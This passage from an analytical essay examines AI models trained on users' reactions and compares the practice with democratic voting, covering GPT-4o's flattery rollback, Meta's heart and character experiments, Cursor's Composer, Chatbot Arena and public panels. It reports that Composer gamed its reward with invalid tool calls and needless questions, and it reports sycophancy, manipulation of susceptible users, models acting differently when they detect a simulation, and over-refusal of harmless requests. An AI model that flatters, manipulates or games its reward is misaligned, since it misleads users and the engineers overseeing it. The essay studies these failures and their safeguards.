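Each figure is the estimated effect of the sycophantic version. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. It changed their view of the dispute much more than it changed their quality ratings, so the ratings were a poor guide to how far the AI had influenced people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*. Across its three experiments, with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

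Each participant saw only one version of the AI, much like a user who gives a thumbs-up without knowing what else the chatbot could have said. The experiments therefore do not show whether people would still choose flattery if they saw it beside an honest answer.

Ratings from real users provide similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, for signs that the AI could disempower people in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate in conversations where this potential was moderate or severe. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. The paper acknowledges that some users may sincerely want to hand over decisions. The people who click thumbs-up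 may also not be typical.

Side-by-side comparisons are more reassuring. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to measure how strongly responses agreed with the user in three large collections of human choices. They separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where the user needed correcting.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen response agreed more | Equally | Less |
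|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to judge as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The two responses often agreed with the user equally. When one agreed more, raters picked it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

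By the arithmetic of the Sydney example, strong optimisation would still amplify a 59% preference if that preference also held when users were wrong. Whether it holds then depends on the raters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

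The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect the bias to be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the gap could have other causes. If the conjecture is right, a company could reduce sycophancy by having people other than the user rate the responses, though they would know less about what the user wanted.

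### What models learn from feedback

In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving normally with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. This suggests that a good average rating can hide serious harm to a few people. The simulated users were themselves language models, so the experiment did not show how real people would respond.

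In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) review evidence that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can lead to broader misbehaviour, including deception. They also warn that updating the reward model alongside the AI system may not help, because both can develop the same blind spots. This is a particular concern for continuous feedback, where each new version of the system shapes the responses that people rate next.

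One response is to replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training a small model with criteria based on values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to reward flattery. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised these values than when they played them down. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the wording of the criteria matters as much as the wording of a ballot question.

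Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

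## AI products trained on users' reactions: what has been observed

Whether a biased signal harms a real product depends on how much weight the company gives it and what the company checks before release. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each given enough detail about products they trained on users' reactions to test the four predictions. All three are reporting on themselves, and companies have little reason to write up failed experiments that they dropped.

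### Improvements that made ChatGPT a flatterer

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers made many small adjustments to the training, tested them separately and then combined them in a single model.

The April update changed how training used people's feedback, how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic. The changes included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The released model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

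An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.2 to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.1 higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher. If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 10, the trained model gives the flattering answer about 5% of the time with neither change, 27% with one and 73% with both.

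In this example, a test for sycophancy would have caught the problem after a single change. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, even though its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The tests it did run looked good, but flattery can raise everything the live test measured.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

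The update resembles an incoherent bundle because changes that passed separately added up to a model that OpenAI did not want. It differs from the budget example, where no voter chose the winning package, because engineers approved the separate changes and users in the live test tried the whole package and liked it. The college with too few parking spaces is a closer parallel. There, the right answer on permits depended on what happened to the garage, and whether thumbs data would improve GPT-4o likewise depended on what else was changing. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. OpenAI did test the combination it meant to release, but the test did not reveal the problem because it measured approval.

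The company spent the weekend after the release watching how people used the model. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation), and this quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. The next day it began returning to the earlier model.

OpenAI then added a sycophancy test to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, even when live tests look good. It planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle ones. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, the company called thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "often useful" and did not rule out training on it again. In October 2026 it was still working to make ChatGPT disagree with people when they are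 wrong, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

### The model that kept saying goodbye

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows the effect of a user signal more clearly, because the three versions of the model differed only in the weight that training gave to hearts. Han and colleagues published these results:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
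| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction describes the 28% rise in hearts as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the detailed results show losses in both. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lighter weight and 16% with the heavier one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size of the loss. With the heavier weight, the gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original model's typical response about 56% of the time, a noticeable but moderate loss. With the lighter weight,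 the figure is 52%.

The gains were small in absolute terms. The heavier weight produced only 280 more hearts per million messages, and the lighter weight produced 97 more, with a margin of error from 7 to 187. That range is probably too narrow, because Meta assigned whole users to each version but calculated the range as if every message came from a different person. The lighter weight's 9.7% rise could therefore be partly or wholly chance, but the heavier weight's 28% rise is too large for that.

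People often sent a heart as they left, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training made the model say goodbye more often, even though the goodbyes had not caused the hearts. When one person typed gibberish several times in a row, the version that gave hearts more weight answered each message by saying goodbye and wishing them a good day. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

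The reward model also barely distinguished accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. It gave lower scores to justified refusals, too, because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the data hardly helped, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Hearts were still a good way to compare models that had not been trained to collect them. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so Meta could estimate the result of a live test before running it. Problems began when Meta trained models to increase that score.

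The experiment offers suggestive evidence of low-turnout capture. Hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone in a model that people also use to find recipes and train times. But Han and colleagues did not compare people who send hearts with the majority who never do, so we can't tell whether that majority disliked the new tone.

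### Why Meta went back to trained annotators

A second team at Meta spent longer on the same problem and came to distrust the signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Meta aimed for engagement, which it measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did.

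In week-long live tests, Meta compared each of the eight public versions with the one already in use. Seven raised engagement. If each version had been as likely to lower engagement as to raise it, the chance of seven or more increases would be about 3.5%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Version 14 increased regular use by 8.8% and the amount of use by 11.2%.

Version 12 failed, as regular use hardly changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. On conversations taken from real users, the reward model had scored version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations with internal testers, this win rate was only 43.7%. Training had produced responses that the reward model overrated. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Unlike a large majority in a referendum, a very high win rate may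 mean that the model being trained has learned to exploit the reward model.

Nie and colleagues concluded that models trained to predict users' reactions are unsuitable for direct optimisation, for four reasons. People often leave a clarifying question unrated and give their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers over questions. They also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of praise to complaint differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so the reward model can predict approval by recognising the type instead of judging the response. The reward model also gives too much weight to how happy the person already seemed before the response.

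Meta therefore based its main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of responses. It used two user signals, thumbs-ups and whether the person continued the chat within ten minutes, as additional scores for selecting good training examples. In a small study, both signals ranked successive versions much as the annotators' reward model did. As with hearts, users' reactions were reasonably useful for judging whole models but worked poorly as a training target.

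Annotators are not a neutral authority either. When three annotators judged the same pair of responses, reward models agreed with a randomly chosen one about 60% of the time, and with the panel about 71% of the time when all three agreed. Meta also asked annotators which response was more engaging. Replacing users with annotators made the reward harder to game but did not change the product's purpose, and a week of heavier use does not show that people were better off.

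As one precaution against capture, Meta limited any single character to 3% of the conversations it sampled for training. Without the limit, fans of a few famous characters could have shaped how all the others talked. Officials running a referendum cannot set a similar limit on the share of votes that comes from one enthusiastic town.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, far more often than either Meta team updated theirs. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from people's work with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and runs it through a set of tests. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version.

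Jackson and colleagues report that in live tests on Composer 1.5, the method made the model's edits stay in people's code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut waiting times by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company gives neither base rates nor margins of error. But they concern what people did with the code, which is harder to influence with a charming reply than a heart reaction is.

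Updating a model quickly has a technical advantage that critics of frequent voting would not expect, because reactions to an old version are less useful for finding the current version's errors. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old reactions also makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Nie and colleagues found some evidence for this advantage with Meta's characters. They trained the same model once on recent conversations and once on conversations with earlier versions. People used the version trained on recent conversations 10.6% more.

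Composer also learned to cheat in two ways. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

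The other exploit was harder to recognise because it looked like politeness. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it did not write could not count against it. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Engineers monitoring the model saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

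Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases a model's incentive to cheat but also makes cheating more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users with work to finish will complain. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor adds that training on real use also helps because a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and then behave differently than it does with customers.

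The argument holds where users notice the cheating and the company records their annoyance. Neither trick fully met those conditions. Users must have run into the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance never affected the reward. Engineers, not users, found the problem with the needless questions, by watching a chart. Programmers can also catch a bad answer more easily than most people, because they can check whether the code runs. Somebody who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a marriage has no such test, and the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it.

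People's reactions to one product can also be used to train another that they never rated. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). Cursor says that Grok 4.5, a model for law and finance as well as software, was trained partly on trillions of tokens of data from developers' work with Cursor's agents. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the Cursor product had become Grok Build by the end of November 2026. Unlike a Swiss voter, who knows which law a ballot concerns, a programmer who kept a piece of code in the spring had no way to know which model that choice would later help train.

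### The choice of signal decides the direction

The prediction about agenda-setters does best in these cases. Each company chose which reaction to count, and the model changed accordingly.

| What the company counted | What the reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Hearts on Meta's assistant | Goodbyes and fewer follow-up questions |
| Thumbs-ups on Meta's characters | Long answers instead of clarifying questions |
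| The quality of Composer's edits | Clarifying questions instead of risky edits |
| Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs on ChatGPT | Agreement and flattery |

Meta's signals discouraged clarifying questions and Cursor's encouraged them, though nobody had decided in either case how many questions a good assistant should ask. Meta's own signals also conflict. Hearts reward a response that ends the conversation, while a measure of whether people keep chatting rewards one that prolongs it. The same people could push a model in opposite directions, depending on which reactions the engineers count. By contrast, the wording of a ballot question shifts a few percent of the vote and rarely reverses its meaning.

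Han and colleagues write that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes", followed by checks on the resulting model, but they published their reasons for choosing hearts. Thumbs-downs could also have been used. A ten-point rise in their share was associated with 7% lower odds that a new user would stay, almost as strong a link as the one for hearts. Nobody outside the company had a say in the choice, whereas Californians who dislike the Attorney General's title for a petition can challenge it in court.

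The weight of a signal matters as much as its nature. Meta kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, but adding hearts at 0.3 raised the total to 1.3 and reduced helpfulness's share from 70% to 54%. Han and colleagues explain the loss of helpfulness in much the same way, as the result of a limited budget for optimisation. OpenAI describes a similar dilution, in which a main signal lost influence when others were added.

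### Drift more than reversal

The behavior of these products more often moved in one direction until somebody intervened than flipped back and forth, as critics of frequent votes expect decisions to do. Goodbyes became more frequent as the weight on hearts rose. Composer's rate of edits kept falling. The share of positive responses from Meta's characters rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 versions, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement.

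A small bias in a signal eventually outweighs much larger random errors, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose each update moves some trait, such as cheerfulness, by about 1 unit in a random direction, and by another 0.3 units in the direction that the signal favours. Random steps add up only with the square root of their number, so after 100 updates they will typically have moved the model about

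√100 × 1 = 10 units

from where it started, while the bias will have moved it

100 × 0.3 = 30 units

One hundred updates take three weeks at Cursor's fastest pace, but would take about 20 years at the pace of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o. Cursor's updates are presumably much smaller, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but frequent updates still leave less time to notice a drift before it has gone far.

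Drift can also come from the conversations themselves. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their model from overusing emojis by hiding every emoji from the reward model. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation, and the reward model could not discourage this because the emojis were hidden from it. Something similar happens in an electorate when people vote for what they have got used to, although a ballot paper does not include past results in the way that a model's input includes earlier messages.

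Some behaviours did reverse. Before Meta launched its characters, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose above 30% in internal tests of versions 5 and 6, then settled at around 20%. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12 and came down after Meta adjusted its guidelines for annotators. In both cases engineers were correcting a problem they had learned about, as OpenAI's were when it withdrew its update, so none of these reversals clearly counts as volatility.

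Meta's data also allow a rough check on whether annotators' judgments were stable. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch but only 56% to 58% in the three later batches. The conversations had probably changed more than the annotators' standards. A reward model trained on all four batches predicted 74% or 75% of the choices in each, which would be difficult if annotators had started to prefer what they used to reject. The annotators worked from nearly constant guidelines, however, so these results are weak evidence about the public's tastes.

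Volatility would also be hard to detect in the published record. If a model switched between two habits every few hours, the switching would be visible only in a chart of many consecutive versions, and Cursor has published such charts for only a few measures. Companies are also more likely to describe problems they have solved. Meta's report on version 12 and Cursor's report on its two tricks both end with a fix, and OpenAI explained its failure after the public had seen it.

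### What a release test can stop

Most of these companies put a check between users' reactions and the release of a new model, much as Switzerland puts a parliamentary stage between a petition and a vote. The strictest published rule applies to a less well-known product, a language model that rewrites people's queries for a video search service. *CoRe* (2026) describes this model, which its engineers had retrained every week for more than five months. A new version replaces the old one only if it passes on several measures, including the length of its rewritten queries and how often they reach the length limit. An earlier version had learned to raise its reward by being wordy, and the engineers added a penalty for length.

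The rule resembles the Swiss double majority, since a gain on one count cannot make up for a loss on another. If an update raises the reward but doubles the share of queries that hit the limit, the engineers hold it back. *CoRe* gives the reasoning that long-term drift is rarely worth a single week's gain. Such a rule also blocks harmless changes. If a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing each of five tests by accident, and the tests are independent, it will be held back

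1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

of the time. When the next attempt is a week away, that is a small price. It was a much larger one for the Swiss family policy amendment of 2013, which most voters had approved.

If engineers compare each version in release tests only with the one before it, they may accept a series of losses that are each too small to notice, as in the example of the villages and their clinic. A model that loses half a percent of some ability with every update keeps only about 61% of it after 100 updates. Engineers can guard against this by also comparing new versions with a fixed older one, or by setting a minimum score for every version. The risk also depends on which model each version starts from. Each weekly version of the video search model began from the previous week's, so an unnoticed fault could carry over. Meta built its characters on the same original model, Llama 3.1, and carried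 over mainly the data.

Unlike tests, fixed limits restrict how far training can go before anybody looks at the result. Meta's ceiling on win rates and its penalty for moving away from the original model are two examples. Han and colleagues suggest a third, which is to count a heart only if the response also scored well for helpfulness. That would let a model say goodbye when the person really is leaving, without rewarding it for doing so in the middle of a conversation.

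Limits and tests don't protect against a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Meta could count the word "bye", and Cursor could chart edits, once they knew what to look for. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something that had no measure yet. That is a good reason to let expert testers delay a release, although they will sometimes delay a good one, and a veto moves the decision further from users.

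### Loops that run with less supervision

During the second half of 2026, engineers also described systems in which a language model decides what to try on users next. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents an agent that proposes changes to a live recommender, the software that picks what people see in an app. The agent reads the results of each live test, then refines the promising changes or tries something else. Human experts step in only to deal with risks to the whole system. They don't modify the agent's proposals or judge whether a change is beneficial.

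That makes the agent an agenda-setter, since it chooses which alternatives users face after seeing how they responded to the last ones. In McKelvey's theorem, voters judge each proposal on its own, and a proposer who knows their preferences can lead them to a result they all like less than the starting point. App users resemble those voters because they cannot think ahead about tests they cannot see, but the agent, unlike the proposer, has to learn their preferences as it goes. The agent pursues whatever objective its operators set, rather than a favourite policy of its own as a politician does. If that objective is a biased signal, the agent will search for ways to raise it more persistently than a team of engineers could.

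*CORAL* (2026) describes a more restricted design. A language model again adjusts a live recommender in repeated cycles and records the results of its earlier decisions, but it can only divide a limited budget among the recommender's components, and its tools enforce that limit. It cannot rewrite how the recommender searches or ranks. If the signal is biased, the damage is limited by what the model can change. Similarly, a school superintendent in Oregon could ask voters for a larger budget but could not change the budget that would apply if they rejected it.

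All these systems depend on live tests, which have a flaw that appears only when people adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what people ask a model depends on how it answered them before. A model can therefore improve its results by changing what people ask, without giving better answers. Suppose a chatbot satisfies people on 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and half of all requests are easy. Its success rate is 65%. If a new version discourages people from making hard requests, so that 80% are easy, the rate rises to 80% even though the chatbot handles neither kind of request any better.

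The opposite error is also possible. If a new version satisfies people on 50% of hard requests instead of 40%, and they respond by making 80% of their requests hard ones, its overall success rate falls to 58%. Engineers who trusted that figure would reject a better model. They could avoid both mistakes by scoring every version on the same fixed set of requests. But *When Both Sides Adapt* notes that some improvements appear only after people have learned what a new model can do, and neither a fixed set of requests nor a one-week test gives people the chance to learn.

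## Campaigns, online votes and citizen panels that have shaped AI systems and platforms

Unlike most people in a live test, those who join a protest, vote on a company's policy or sit on a citizen panel know that their views may count, so they can organise, argue and change their minds.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers, as Fortune (2026) reports. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o again, and it did so on 13 February.

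OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it was now retiring the model because newer versions had better personalities and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure probably understates demand, because people without a subscription could not choose GPT-4o. If it covers all users, and 5% of them were subscribers, then 2% of those who had the choice were choosing GPT-4o. Wu (2026) adds in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that by late September 2025 ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had picked. This may have driven away some of the people who valued GPT-4o most. Even so, only a minority of users still preferred it.

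A petition to bring back GPT-4o had 21,900 signatures shortly after the model's retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). By comparison, 0.1% of even 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people.

The protest posts came from a much smaller group. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, for instance at work. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

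Lai also found that about half of the posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" talked about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so this is weak evidence that taking away the choice turned private grief into a political demand.

Wu followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. In 46% of the posts that included a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to the model. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking how reliably it identified demands, so the small gap between these figures means little. Posting peaked around the February retirement, so the campaign drew more posts when it failed than when it succeeded. This suggests that the number of posts alone did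 not decide the outcome.

### An intense minority or the people most affected

The August reversal looks like low-turnout capture if we judge by the number of people involved. A few hundred accounts wrote the English-language posts, and OpenAI reversed its decision before it could have learned much about what everyone else wanted.

But the people who stood to lose the most may have deserved more weight than people who hardly noticed the change. Storable votes, which people can save for the questions they care about most, rest on the same idea. Restoring GPT-4o also took very little from anyone else, since GPT-5 remained the default and OpenAI paid to run the older model. Restoring it didn't overrule a majority, so "capture" is the wrong word for it.

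The word fits better where the campaign influenced models that everybody uses. OpenAI wrote that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities. Protest posts are poor evidence of how warm most people want a chatbot to be. OpenAI reduced the conflict by letting users choose a tone and adjust the warmth, so part of the decision no longer had to be made for everyone.

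Strong feelings are also an uncertain guide to what benefits people, especially with GPT-4o, which had already needed a rollback for flattery. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. If so, a company that gives in to intense protest favors the models that create the most dependence. This argument is weaker for people who had built GPT-4o into their work, and attachment alone does not show that anyone was harmed.

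Both groups had a good claim to notice and time to adapt, but not to a veto. They got no notice in August and two weeks' notice in January. OpenAI also said in January that it was not changing its API, the service programmers use to access its models, for the moment. Wu reports that four days after the retirement, the company removed the API model that had tracked ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. The newest GPT-4o version left in the API dated from November 2024.

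### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009, after protests over a change to its terms, Facebook (2009) promised to let users review, comment on and vote on its governing documents. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, reports that a proposal went to a vote if it drew 7,000 comments, and that the result bound the company if at least 30% of active users took part.

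| Vote | Main question | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New governing documents, including the voting system | 0.32% | 74% in favour | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Changes to the terms and data policy | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted them anyway |
| December 2012 | Further changes, including an end to voting | 0.06% | 88% against | Adopted them anyway |

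The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reports the 2009 turnout. The 2012 turnouts are based on Facebook's voter counts. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the June count of 342,632, and Facebook vice president Elliot Schrage announced the December count of 668,872 in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

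Facebook ignored the 30% rule in 2009, when voters agreed with the company, but relied on it twice in 2012, when they disagreed. The rules allowed this because a result below the threshold was only advisory, so no vote ever made Facebook do something it did not want to do. After the first vote, the company said it would consider lowering the threshold, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009), but the 30% rule was still in force at the last vote.

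eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* points out that as Facebook grew, votes became easier to trigger but harder to make binding. In 2009, when Facebook had 200 million users, one comment for every 29,000 users was enough to force a vote, and a binding result needed 60 million voters. By December 2012, one comment for every 151,000 users was enough, but a binding result needed about 318 million voters, roughly the population of the United States.

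Activists reached the 7,000 comments needed to trigger a vote partly by copying and pasting, according to Consumer Watchdog. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Schrage argued that this trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. The criticism was fair, but Facebook could have raised the threshold or required comments from a broad sample of users. Instead it proposed to abolish voting, and users had to accept or reject this along with changes to its message filters and its use of Instagram data.

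Many commenters on the last vote complained that nobody had told them about it in time. Some found Facebook's notice in a spam folder after voting had closed. Schrage said the company had made substantial efforts to notify users through emails and news feeds. The 5,269 comments that Engelmann and colleagues studied all came from people who had found the discussion, so they can't show how many others never heard of the vote.

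We also can't tell from the 88% result what most users wanted, because the 668,872 voters chose to take part, and people who dislike a change have more reason to vote on it. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point. Even a random sample of 1,000 users, with a margin of about three points, would have been better evidence of general opinion than the vote.

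### Who gets to stand in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website, has a steadier supply of voters. Anybody can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators use the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a ranking that is very influential in the AI industry. The operators also decide which models to pair, and companies decide which models to enter.

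*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions in private and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models were in the ranking.

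Private testing helps a company partly through luck. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best copy will, on average, score about 20 points above the model's true level. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company can exploit random error if it may test many times and publish once. LMArena also estimated that the benefit was small, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and would disappear as people voted on the released model. This is a good answer to the problem of luck if enough new votes come in before anyone relies on the score.

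Private testing also lets a company find the version of its model that Arena voters like best. Two versions of another Cohere model, for instance, scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version that wins in the Arena may not be the best for other users, partly because Arena voters lean towards agreeable answers.

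Companies whose models appear more often also get more training data, because they can collect the prompts those models receive. On some days, one model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of contests, while the small company Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of all the data. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so it does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

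LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that leading models appeared more often because this gave visitors a better experience. But the same rule for everyone still favours a company with 27 versions to test over a university with one. A Swiss initiative committee can poll voters on different wordings, but it cannot hold 27 votes and keep the result it likes.

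The rules have since become clearer. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the operators mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. They also keep a public list of retired models. That policy, dated April, still allows new or leading models to appear more often. Another version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't mention these extra appearances but still permits adjustments for "overall user experience".

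Singh and colleagues mainly proposed that the operators publish every score and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. The operators did not accept these proposals, and companies can still test many versions anonymously and receive the results privately.

### Asking a chosen group

A panel or survey avoids the worst problem of Facebook's votes, because the organisers choose who takes part. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

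The organisers removed duplicate proposals and those without broad support, then turned the rest into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A research model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released.

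When people vote on each rule separately, the rules they approve may conflict. A majority may want a chatbot to respect people's choices, and another majority may want it to protect people from harm. If nobody has voted on what the chatbot should do when the two conflict, that decision is left to somebody at the company or to the model itself.

For its collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible responses to contested prompts and give their reasons. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where the two differed, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some. The participants were not a random sample of ChatGPT's users or of the world's population. Their answers led to changes in the Model Spec,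 so any effect on a model depends on how OpenAI trains it to follow that document.

Meta's Community Forums gave people more time to think. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a forum on generative AI. Participants read briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. The survey covered topics such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations and how human it should seem. Most participants in each country accepted chatbots using past conversations if the company told people about it. Meta used the results as advice, so it is hard to trace any particular feature to them.

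In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta and Cohere. A shared forum should make it harder for any one company to choose only questions that suit it, although the companies may still share interests.

### How much power the company gives up

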